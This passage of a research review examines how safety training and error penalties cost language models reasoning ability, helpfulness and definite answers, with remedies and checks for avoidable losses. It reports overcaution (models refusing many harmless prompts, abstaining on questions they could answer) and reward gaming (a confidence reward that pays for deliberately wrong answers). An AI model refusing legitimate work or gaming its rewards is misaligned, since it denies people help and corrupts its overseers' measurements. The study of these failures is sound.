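Lin and colleagues reduce the damage by averaging the model's parameters from before and after the training. This balanced new behaviour and old abilities better than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including stopping the training early. They also applied a version that averages some layers more than others to Zephyr-7B-β, a publicly released chatbot. Its reading score rose from 37.47 to 38.93, its translation score rose from 36.55 to 37.23, and the share of its replies that a judge preferred to GPT-4's rose from 8.10% to 9.32%. The averaged version therefore did better than the released one on all three measures, though none of them counts harmful answers. Lin and colleagues say this reduces the loss of general ability but does not eliminate it.

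### Whether this is the same failure

When a chatbot refuses a chemistry question because it sounds dangerous, the refusal helps keep it within its harm limit. If a chatbot starts getting long division wrong after safety training, the mistakes don't make it any safer. They are usually a side effect of changing parameters that support both refusing and arithmetic, so training the model to refuse also disturbs its arithmetic.

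A safety tax meets the three-part test whenever another attainable model is just as safe and keeps its abilities, whatever caused the loss. But the cause affects how hard the loss is to remove. Training that measures only harm pushes a model toward over-refusal but not toward bad arithmetic, which a developer may be able to prevent without giving up any safety.

The distinction no longer holds when a harmful answer requires the ability that the model has lost. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked a model for a Spanish swear word beginning with "f". Before safety training, the model found one after several hundred words of reasoning. After one kind of safety training, it still tried to help but wrongly concluded that no such word existed.

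Shorter reasoning can have the same effect in *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, a model whose users can switch the reasoning off without changing any parameters. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% at one size and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest model, where the difference could be due to chance. Safety training could therefore lower a model's harm score, and so meet the constraint, merely by teaching it to reason less.

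A model can look safer because it fails to finish its answers. On one benchmark, VibeThinker-3B reached a final answer for only 63.8% of the harmful prompts. Latif and colleagues found that 18.3% of those answers were unsafe, but the rate drops to 11.7% if the missing answers count as safe.

Still, a model can be safe without reasoning less. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models.

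### How much reasoning models lost

Huang and colleagues measured how much general ability safety training removed from three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built from the same ordinary Qwen model. They trained each one on about 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every response consists of the thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal. In SafeChain, the model first reasons at length about the request.

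The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that each model answered harmfully. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Safety data | GPQA before | GPQA after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 58.59 | 35.35 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 58.59 | 51.52 | 60.4 | 30.8 |
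| DeepSeek-32B | DirectRefusal | 55.56 | 40.40 | 50.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-32B | SafeChain | 55.56 | 54.55 | 50.7 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 49.49 | 34.85 | 29.5 | 1.2 |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 49.49 | 41.41 | 29.5 | 30.5 |

Huang and colleagues also gave s1.1-32B two maths tests. Its average over all three tests fell from 63.40% to 56.31% with SafeChain and to 32.49% with DirectRefusal. The ordinary Qwen model averaged 40.76%, so s1.1-32B lost more from DirectRefusal than it had gained from learning to reason.

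LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA after safety training with SafeChain and became no safer. Such training can evidently damage a model's reasoning whether or not it makes the model safer.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, but their evidence is too narrow to support that. They used only *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce fixed responses, and they note that reinforcement learning might give different results. DeepSeek-32B lost only one point from training on the SafeChain responses, which a larger DeepSeek model had written. The researchers suggested that text resembling a model's own output does less damage, which points to a possible remedy. However, DeepSeek-32B's harmful answers also fell only modestly, so the training may simply have changed it less.

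### Training on text the model would not have written

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that suggestion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. In supervised fine-tuning, each word adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gave that word. A word with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training on text in an unfamiliar style therefore changes the parameters a lot, even where the style has nothing to do with safety.

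Their method, DGR, changes the training text before the model learns from it:

1. The model rewrites each safety example's reasoning and answer in its own words.
2. A filter rejects rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or that comment on the rewriting task, and puts the original text back.
3. The model trains on the result in the usual way.

Xie and colleagues tried this on s1.1-7B with three safety datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts, averaged over three safety tests. The table gives both percentages after training.

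| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The R1-ACT result is the clearest case of an avoidable loss. Rewriting the text recovered 21 points of reasoning and left the model's score unchanged on each of the three safety tests. With DirectRefusal, rewriting recovered 30 of the 39 lost points, but safe responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training, fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. A developer who needs the higher rate can't count all 30 points as avoidable.

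Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten, and the model's answers to maths problems stayed closer to the original model's. That similarity is weaker evidence for their explanation than it appears, because a model that gets worse at maths will write different answers whatever the cause.

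Some of the measured tax may be over-refusal. Xie and colleagues attribute the low word overlap to stock safety phrases that the models learned in training, such as "I should not answer this question". A model that responds to an algebra problem this way scores zero on it but may still be able to solve it. On XSTest, the model trained on the original DirectRefusal text complied with only about half of the harmless prompts.

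*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) goes further than rewriting. The model writes its own responses during training, and a frozen copy of it, which also sees safety guidance, corrects each token. With the same data, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than learning from another model or from fixed text the model had written earlier. *EOPSA* (2026), which refines the approach, reports that about 80% of the training signal comes from about 8% of the tokens, and that style changes unrelated to safety distort general ability. Both results fit the view that most of the damage to general ability is incidental.

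Limiting how far the parameters can move also helps. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B with a method that keeps pulling the parameters back toward their starting values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on 200 maths problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Training without this constraint produced 13.8% unsafe responses and 91.5% accuracy. Each result comes from a single training run.

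Xie and colleagues got their best result by combining the two ideas, training s1.1-7B on rewritten DirectRefusal text while adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The model scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its original 57.8%, and gave safe responses to 98.7% of harmful prompts. This suggests that the nine-point loss remaining after full training on the rewritten text was also avoidable. The result needs repeating, though, because in the matching run on the original text, the model's scores on the three safety tests were exactly the same as before training, as if that run had barely changed the model.

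### Rewards for safety and protection for reasoning

Sun and colleagues use reinforcement learning, so the model learns from scores on its own responses. For each harmful request, GPT-4o scores whether the reasoning recognises the danger, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable. The term fits their maths and coding rewards, because a program can check those answers, but the safety rewards are GPT-4o's judgements, which human annotators agreed with 90% to 94% of the time.

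The model trains on safety and reasoning examples together. Each step computes a gradient for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r. If their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse, so the method removes the conflicting part:

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), the inner product is −1 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). The step still improves safety but no longer opposes the reasoning gradient.

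Sun and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the tax, but their proof rules out harm only to a first approximation, which is accurate for small steps, and only on the reasoning examples used to compute g_r. The method picks the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient, to preserve more of that gradient, so it leaves out the examples that most need protecting.

The test results are still good. The table gives averages for three DeepSeek reasoning models. General ability covers maths, coding and knowledge.

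| Parameters | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.98 | 82.66 | 45.94 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 44.03 | 92.80 | 65.50 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 65.80 | 94.28 | 73.35 | 73.84 |

By the definition above, only the 7-billion model has a tax on these averages, of 0.68 points. Some losses on individual tests were larger, and the same model fell from 39.76% to 33.73% on one coding test. The tax was also small to begin with in these models. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, lowered the 7-billion model's score by 3.75 points and the 14-billion model's by less than one, although it left both less safe. Without the gradient correction, the 7-billion model scored about 2.5 points lower in maths and one point lower in coding, so the correction accounts for only part of the result.

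The method reduces the loss of general ability, but the model still refuses many more harmless prompts than before. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of harmless prompts across three tests designed to provoke refusals. After safety training it refused 47.67%, or 22.33% if the training also rewarded helpful answers to such prompts. The general-ability scores appear to come from the version that refused 47.67%, because the safety scores reported with them match that version. Sun and colleagues have therefore shown that a model can become much safer and still reason about as well as before, but they haven't shown that it stays as useful.

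### Larger models

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss and notes that the remedies available at the time still left a slight loss. The newer results are evidence that the loss is not inevitable, but most come from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

Larger models seem to lose less general ability, but size alone does not prevent the loss. Xie and colleagues trained two sizes of s1.1 on the original DirectRefusal text. Average accuracy on the three reasoning tests given to both fell by 47 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 26 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models showed no such loss in 2022, but they were trained on human preferences instead of fixed refusals, and they were tested on ordinary language tasks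 that don't require long reasoning.

The rewriting remedy also worked at 32 billion parameters. Ordinary safety training lowered the larger model's average over four tests from 68.4% to 47.0%, and rewriting the text raised it to 60.1%. The larger model also lost some resistance to jailbreaks, with safe responses falling from 91.6% to 82.0%. Xie and colleagues did not test models of 70 billion parameters or more.

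Sun and colleagues also applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The share of responses whose reasoning correctly identified the risks rose from 37.98% to 72.99%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. They reported no maths or coding scores for this model, so it is unclear whether it kept those abilities as well as the smaller models did.

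## Hedging every answer to avoid being wrong

A language model can keep all its abilities and still become less useful by avoiding definite answers. A chatbot that adds the same warning to every answer never overstates its certainty, but its users can't tell which answers to rely on. A chatbot can also *abstain*, which means declining to answer because it is uncertain rather than because the request is harmful.

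### Calibration without information

Suppose a set of statements is split into two equal halves, and 90% of the statements in the first half are true but only 10% in the second. An informative model gives each statement in the first half a probability of 0.9 and each in the second 0.1, so it is perfectly calibrated. A hedging model gives every statement 0.5, and it is also perfectly calibrated because half of all the statements are true.

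The *Brier score* distinguishes the informative model from the hedging one. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. The informative model scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the hedging model scores 0.5² = 0.25.

To see where the difference comes from, group the statements by the probability the model gave them. Let w be a group's share of all statements, f the stated probability, o the share of the group that is true, and ō the share of all statements that are true. Then

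Brier score = Σ w(f − o)² − Σ w(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so zero is perfect. Resolution measures how well the model separates statements that are likely to be true from the rest. Uncertainty depends only on the statements. The table adds a third model, which gives every statement a probability of 1 or 0.

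| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 1 or 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The overconfident model's forecasts are far more useful than the hedging model's, even though only the hedging model passes a strict calibration test. The hedging model's loss is avoidable if it could have distinguished the two halves. If no attainable model can distinguish them, 0.5 is the best possible forecast.

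Calibration also doesn't measure whether a model's answers are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model has no calibration error if it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, produced something close to the hedging model by training OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to state the probability that its answer was right. Two of the three trained versions stated 29% for about 99% of their answers. Their Brier scores improved because the original model had claimed near-certainty almost every time. But the stated confidence was much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones than the estimates used as training targets. Those estimates came from the original model's own judgements of its answers, so the model already had information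 it could have used to rank them better.

Moon describes this as training that failed to fit. The same recipe worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values.

### Four ways to express doubt

A stated probability is the easiest expression of doubt to check, because anyone can count how often answers given a 70% probability turn out to be right.

Hedging words such as "probably" are harder to check than numerical probabilities because readers interpret them differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each hedged statement by a range of perceived probabilities instead of a single number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), nine models described simulated forecasts by picking from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually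 picked the same phrase for the same forecast, but their choices didn't reliably track the probability. Giving them the key statistics directly didn't fix this, so a model may have a good probability estimate and still lose information when putting it into words.

A blanket disclaimer is the same warning on every answer. It has no resolution, because it doesn't vary with the chance of being right.

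An abstention withholds the answer. It can be as informative as a stated probability if the model abstains mainly when it would have been wrong. In practice, abstaining is hard to distinguish from hedging. When Moon's models could word their replies freely, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence. An automatic grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions although they contained no such declaration.

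### When it pays to answer

Suppose a right answer earns r points, a wrong one costs k points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

rp − k(1 − p)

Answering has a positive expected score when p > k/(r + k), where p is the model's confidence, r is the reward for a correct answer and k is the penalty for a wrong one. With r = 1, the model should answer when its confidence exceeds k/(1 + k). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

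If there is no reward for right answers, r is 0 and the threshold is 100%, so a model does best by abstaining whenever it is less than certain. The threshold drops to 0% if there is no penalty for wrong answers (k is 0), because any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Most tests of language models give no credit for answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that this was true of nine. The tenth, WildBench, might give "I don't know" less credit than an answer containing factual errors. Developers choose between models partly by these scores, so models that guess have an advantage.

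The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues shows how much guessing can hide. They gave two OpenAI models 4,326 factual questions, first without saying how they would score the answers and then telling the models never to abstain.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
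| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

Without an instruction, o4-mini looks more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it is wrong almost four times as often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the preprint, shows a similar gap. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate.

GPT-5-mini also chose fairly well when to abstain. When it was free to abstain, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When it was forced to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 6 points, so about one in ten of the extra answers was right. Even so, it answered too often for a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. With 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, it would score lower than if it had abstained on every question.

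Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

### Training that silences a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that a penalty on errors, another seemingly obvious training reward, can teach a model to abstain on every question, including those it can answer.

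In an invented example, a model gets 95% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right, and training uses equal numbers of each. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0. On average, answering earns 0.8 points on an easy question and loses 2.6 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.4 points per question, compared with 0 for answering none and −0.9 for answering all.

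Each training step slightly raises or lowers the model's inclination to answer, and many of the parameters that control this inclination are the same for all questions. The large losses on hard questions therefore make the model less inclined to answer easy ones too. Similarly, learning to refuse harmful requests makes a model refuse borderline ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.9 toward 0, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement.

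The model then has trouble recovering. If a is its probability of answering, the reward's effect on its inclination to answer is proportional to a(1 − a). This is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.001 when a is 0.1%. Developers usually add a term, the *KL anchor*, that penalises drift from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that the anchor's pull on this inclination contains the same factor, so it also weakens when the model has almost stopped answering, which is when it is most needed.

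They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. On 500 high-accuracy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers made the model answer anyway, it was right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the low-accuracy questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This suggests that most of the model's failures to answer were avoidable and resulted from the reward signal on the low-accuracy questions.

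A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model almost never answered for about 6,000 steps, then recovered until its median probability of answering was back to 1.0, though the mean was only 0.65. A developer who stopped training before the recovery would have ended up with the collapsed model.

The researchers built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and made the model choose between answering and refusing in its first word. They did not test refusals in free text. They cite two studies in which a penalty of 1 reduced false answers without runaway abstention, possibly because the training questions were easier for those models.

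Moon found a less extreme version with ordinary supervised training. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples to answer or say "I don't know" according to a confidence threshold of 50% or 90% in the prompt, then tested it at 75%. The model answered about 1% of questions. It abstained on 94% to 95% of the questions that the original model had an estimated chance above 75% of answering correctly.

The abstention was also easy to undo. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions the model answered from 1% to at least 93%. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less as the threshold rose, as it should, but at the 75% threshold it still did no better than always abstaining. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original two-threshold training beat always abstaining at 75%, though only in a single run.

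### Scoring confidence instead of silence

Che and colleagues address hedging by removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence in each answer, and the developer decides afterwards which answers to show.

The obvious reward for the confidence report, 1 minus the squared error (as in the Brier score), can by itself encourage a model to give worse answers. If the model is right with probability q and reports q as its confidence, its average reward is 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.76 at q = 0.4. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports 0% confidence, its reward is 1. Whenever q is below 50%, lowering it raises the average reward, so a model can gain by giving worse answers to hard questions while still reporting its confidence accurately.

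A separate reward for being right prevents this if it is worth more than 1 point. If the reward is 2 points, honest effort at q = 0.4 earns 1.56 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer still earns 1.

Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, on the same mixture that had made it stop answering. The share of questions with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The confidence scores came from a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, so the result doesn't show that the model can reliably state its confidence in words.

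### Choosing which answers to show

Deciding afterwards which answers to show works only if the confidence estimates have enough resolution. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two estimates for the same answers from Qwen3-14B. The first came from asking the original model whether its answer was correct, then rescaling its response to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. The second came from a *selector*, a copy of the model trained to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer is right, with its output rescaled in the same way.

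The table gives results on 2,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The system showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold.

| Threshold | Estimate | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Original model | 40.2% | 23.0% |
| 65% | Selector | about 41% | 16.2% |
| 85% | Original model | 0.1% | 0% |
| 85% | Selector | 20.9% | 11.3% |

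At the 85% threshold, the original model's estimates were high enough to show only 2 of 2,000 answers. The estimates had been rescaled for calibration, but they separated right answers from wrong ones too weakly for more to pass. The selector showed over 400 answers, and about 89% of them were right. The first system therefore withheld many answers that could have been shown at this threshold.

The gain didn't carry over fully to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Terven and colleagues had fitted all the estimates on TriviaQA. Averaged over both thresholds on NQ-Open, the selector scored better than the original estimates but slightly worse than showing no answers. The automatic grader marked 43% of the answers the selector showed as wrong, including some correct ones, because it accepted only listed wordings. A partial human check moved the score closer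 to zero but not clearly above it.

They also tried four versions of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model directly for answering or abstaining. The differences between the versions varied too much from run to run to show which training choices helped.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Moon tested Kalai and colleagues' proposal on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon gave the models a threshold and told them that abstaining would earn that much credit. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. All 12 would have scored better by always abstaining, since they were right on only 35% to 61% of questions when forced to answer.

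Moon then added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". Abstention rose from 20% to 91%. But with this line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have increased it. The models responded to the wording and almost entirely ignored the penalty.

For comparison, Moon had each model make its best guess, estimated the chance that the guess was right, and applied the threshold outside the model.

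| Threshold | Answered: model decides | Right: model decides | Answered: outside threshold | Right: outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At 50%, the models answered over six times as many questions with the outside threshold, and all 12 scored higher, so they could have avoided much of their abstention. At 75%, the difference in score was too small to be sure it was real. The estimates also relied on the correct answers to other questions from the same datasets. When Moon fitted them on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, a dataset with many obscure facts, the 75% threshold allowed so many wrong answers that abstaining on every question would have scored better.

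### Most models hedge too little

Outside experiments like these, overconfidence is the more common problem. Kalai and colleagues told four leading 2025 models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the penalty for a wrong answer. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each would have scored better by never answering.

They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the prompt didn't state a scoring rule, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

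Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that models use little hedging language because they are biased towards sounding helpful and decisive. In an earlier study they cite, models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the preferred of two replies, may contribute. Moon used multiple-choice questions to compare four model families before and after this training. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed.

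### What tips a model one way or the other

A model is likely to become overconfident when training or testing rewards right answers and counts an abstention as an error. It is likely to hedge all its answers equally when errors are heavily penalized, answering everything would lose it points, and it either can't tell its good answers from its bad ones or isn't taught to.

The same penalty can lead to either outcome, depending on how the training method uses it. Many reinforcement learning methods sample several responses to a question and reward each according to how it compares with the others. If all the responses are answers, the model can learn which answers are better, but not whether abstaining would have been better than any of them. Terven and colleagues note that in this case, under their scoring rule, raising the penalty for answering lowers every reward equally and has no effect.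 A model that always answers can therefore keep doing so despite a large penalty.

GRPO, which works this way, also divides the rewards by their spread within the group. Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions and one is an answer. After the division, the answer counts as +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty for wrong answers. Che and colleagues show that this moves the confidence threshold for answering to 50%. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5 wants the model to answer only above 82% confidence, but once abstentions dominate, training pushes it to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

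## How to detect an avoidable loss

Whether a constraint costs a model accuracy, helpful answers or confident forecasts, a developer can use the same six checks to find out how much of the loss was avoidable:

1. Report how well the model serves each group and each kind of request, next to the number that the constraint targets.
2. Compare the model with a baseline that differs only in the constraint.
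3. Train versions with several penalty weights, plot them and look for dominated models.
4. Test pairs of cases that look alike but differ in whether the danger is real.
5. Move the threshold at which the model refuses, abstains or decides.
6. Try to restore the missing ability with a new prompt or a little retraining.

### Report levels beside gaps

In this invented example, a hospital wants its screening model to find the same share of ill patients in two groups.

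| Model | Ill patients found, group A | Ill patients found, group B | Gap | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 10% |
| Model P | 71% | 70% | 1 point | 10% |
| Model Q | 86% | 85% | 1 point | 10% |

P and Q both cut the gap from 10 points to 1, so they look equally good if the hospital reports only the gap. But compared with the baseline, for every 1,000 ill patients in each group, P misses 190 more in group A and 100 more in group B, while Q misses 40 more in group A and 50 fewer in group B. If Q is attainable, all of group B's loss under P was avoidable, and so was most of group A's. The last column is included because a model can find more ill patients simply by flagging nearly everyone.

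Overall accuracy would expose P, but it is less useful when there are many small groups. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) studies groups defined by several attributes at once, such as sex, age and skin tone. Most people belong to neither the best-served nor the worst-served group, so accuracy can fall a lot for both groups while overall accuracy hardly changes.

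A common measure for such groups, differential fairness, is the logarithm of the best-served group's rate divided by the worst-served group's. Suppose one model finds 60% of true cases in its best-served group and 50% in its worst-served, while another finds 95% and 65%. The first scores 0.18 and the second 0.38. A lower score counts as fairer, so the first model ranks as fairer even though the second finds more true cases in both groups.

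Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a measure that also counts how badly the worst-served group does:

score = α · (error rate of the worst-served group) + (1 − α) · R

R compares the error rates of the best-served and worst-served groups, and α sets the weight of each part of the score. They recommend α = 0.5 by default and 0.75 where the worst-served group matters most. Lower scores again count as fairer.

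One test of the combined score used models that detect smiles in celebrity photographs. An ordinary model wrongly detected a smile in 8% of cases in the best-served group and 36% in the worst-served. FairGrad, a fairness method that changes how much each group counts in training, raised these rates to 14% and 39%. Differential fairness improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34, although both groups were worse off. The combined score reflected the loss, worsening from 0.31 to 0.40.

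However, it may have caught it for the wrong reason. In the printed formula, R is the lower error rate divided by the higher one, so it rises as the groups' error rates become more alike. The published scores fit this formula. With α = 0.5, a model that errs 30% of the time in both groups would score 0.65, while one that errs 30% of the time in one group and 1% in the other would score 0.17 and count as much fairer.

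A worked example in the same paper fits a more sensible version, in which R is 1 minus that ratio. But when applied to the published error rates, this version would rate FairGrad as fairer than the ordinary model unless α was above about 0.8, higher than any recommended setting. The error rates show the loss without any choice of α, so a developer should publish them next to any combined score.

Tests of hedging also need to score accuracy and non-hallucination separately, as the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) does for the factual questions in its Intelligence Index v5. A model that declined every question would give no false answers, but its accuracy would be zero.

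Levels are also comparable only if they cover the same cases. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 borderline requests safely, and its safe answers average 7 out of 10 for helpfulness. After safety training, it refuses 50 of the requests and safely answers the 50 easiest, with an average of 8. A developer who scores helpfulness only over safe answers would see an improvement. If requests without a safe answer count as zero, average helpfulness over all 100 falls from 5.6 to 4.0.

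### Use a matched baseline

A fair baseline has the same design, starting parameters and data as the constrained model, and is tuned just as carefully. If the constrained model received extra training, the baseline should receive the same amount without the constraint, because further training alone can change a model's abilities. A poorly matched baseline can exaggerate the loss. This probably happened with one of the robust classifiers in VanillaBench, which had a doubtful baseline.

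An untuned baseline can make the constraint look better than it is. Maheshwari and colleagues let both their ordinary model and the fairness methods train on balanced numbers of examples from each group, and the fairness methods then showed no consistent advantage. In the celebrity photographs, the best method beat the ordinary model by 26 points for the worst-served group when one attribute defined the groups, but by only 3 points when four attributes did. Every method, including ordinary training, did worse for that group as the number of attributes grew, which Maheshwari and colleagues attribute to having fewer training examples per group.

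Developers should test both the baseline and the constrained model on held-out data, since some vision methods enforced equality only on their training images. They should also train each model several times with different random seeds. If the baseline's accuracy varies by two points between runs, a two-point loss in one run is weak evidence that the constraint reduced accuracy.

### Look for dominated models

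A single constrained model may do badly only because its developer picked a bad penalty weight. Training the model separately with several weights, such as 0.1, 1 and 10, gives a set of points to plot, with constraint satisfaction on one axis and performance on the other. If a higher weight lowers performance without improving constraint satisfaction, that weight is too high. The plot should also include other training methods. If every point from one method is worse on both axes than some point from another, none of the tested weights will fix the first method.

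Public test results can serve as a rough version of this plot. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five safety tests so that developers would report comparable results. One, HarmBench, uses harmful requests, and another, XSTest, also tests for over-refusal. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six models as of November 2025, where 1 is perfect.

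| Model | HarmBench | XSTest | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 matches or beats every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro on both HarmBench and XSTest. It scored 58 points higher than Grok-4 on HarmBench and the same on XSTest, so at least on these tests, a model can resist more harmful requests without mishandling more borderline ones. Most of Grok-4's weakness doesn't show in the average score.

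This is still a much weaker comparison than a plot of one model at several weights, because the six models come from different developers. XSTest is also too easy to separate the models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which has results for 81 models, marks the test as saturated. The test has 450 prompts, so a difference of 0.01 is only four or five prompts.

### Test whether a better model's lead is real

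When there are few test cases, one model can beat another by luck. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical test that accounts for this in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*. The test addresses the legal problem described earlier, in which a challenger must show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

Let U_r and U_b be an algorithm's accuracy for groups r and b. A new algorithm improves on the existing one if

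- U_r(new) / U_r(old) > 1 + Δ_r
- U_b(new) / U_b(old) > 1 + Δ_b
- gap(new) / gap(old) < 1 − Δ_f

With all three Δs at zero, the new algorithm must be more accurate for both groups and have a smaller gap, so levelling down can't pass. Setting Δ_r and Δ_b to −0.02 would allow each group to lose up to 2% of its accuracy. The test works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to build a candidate algorithm by any reasonable method.
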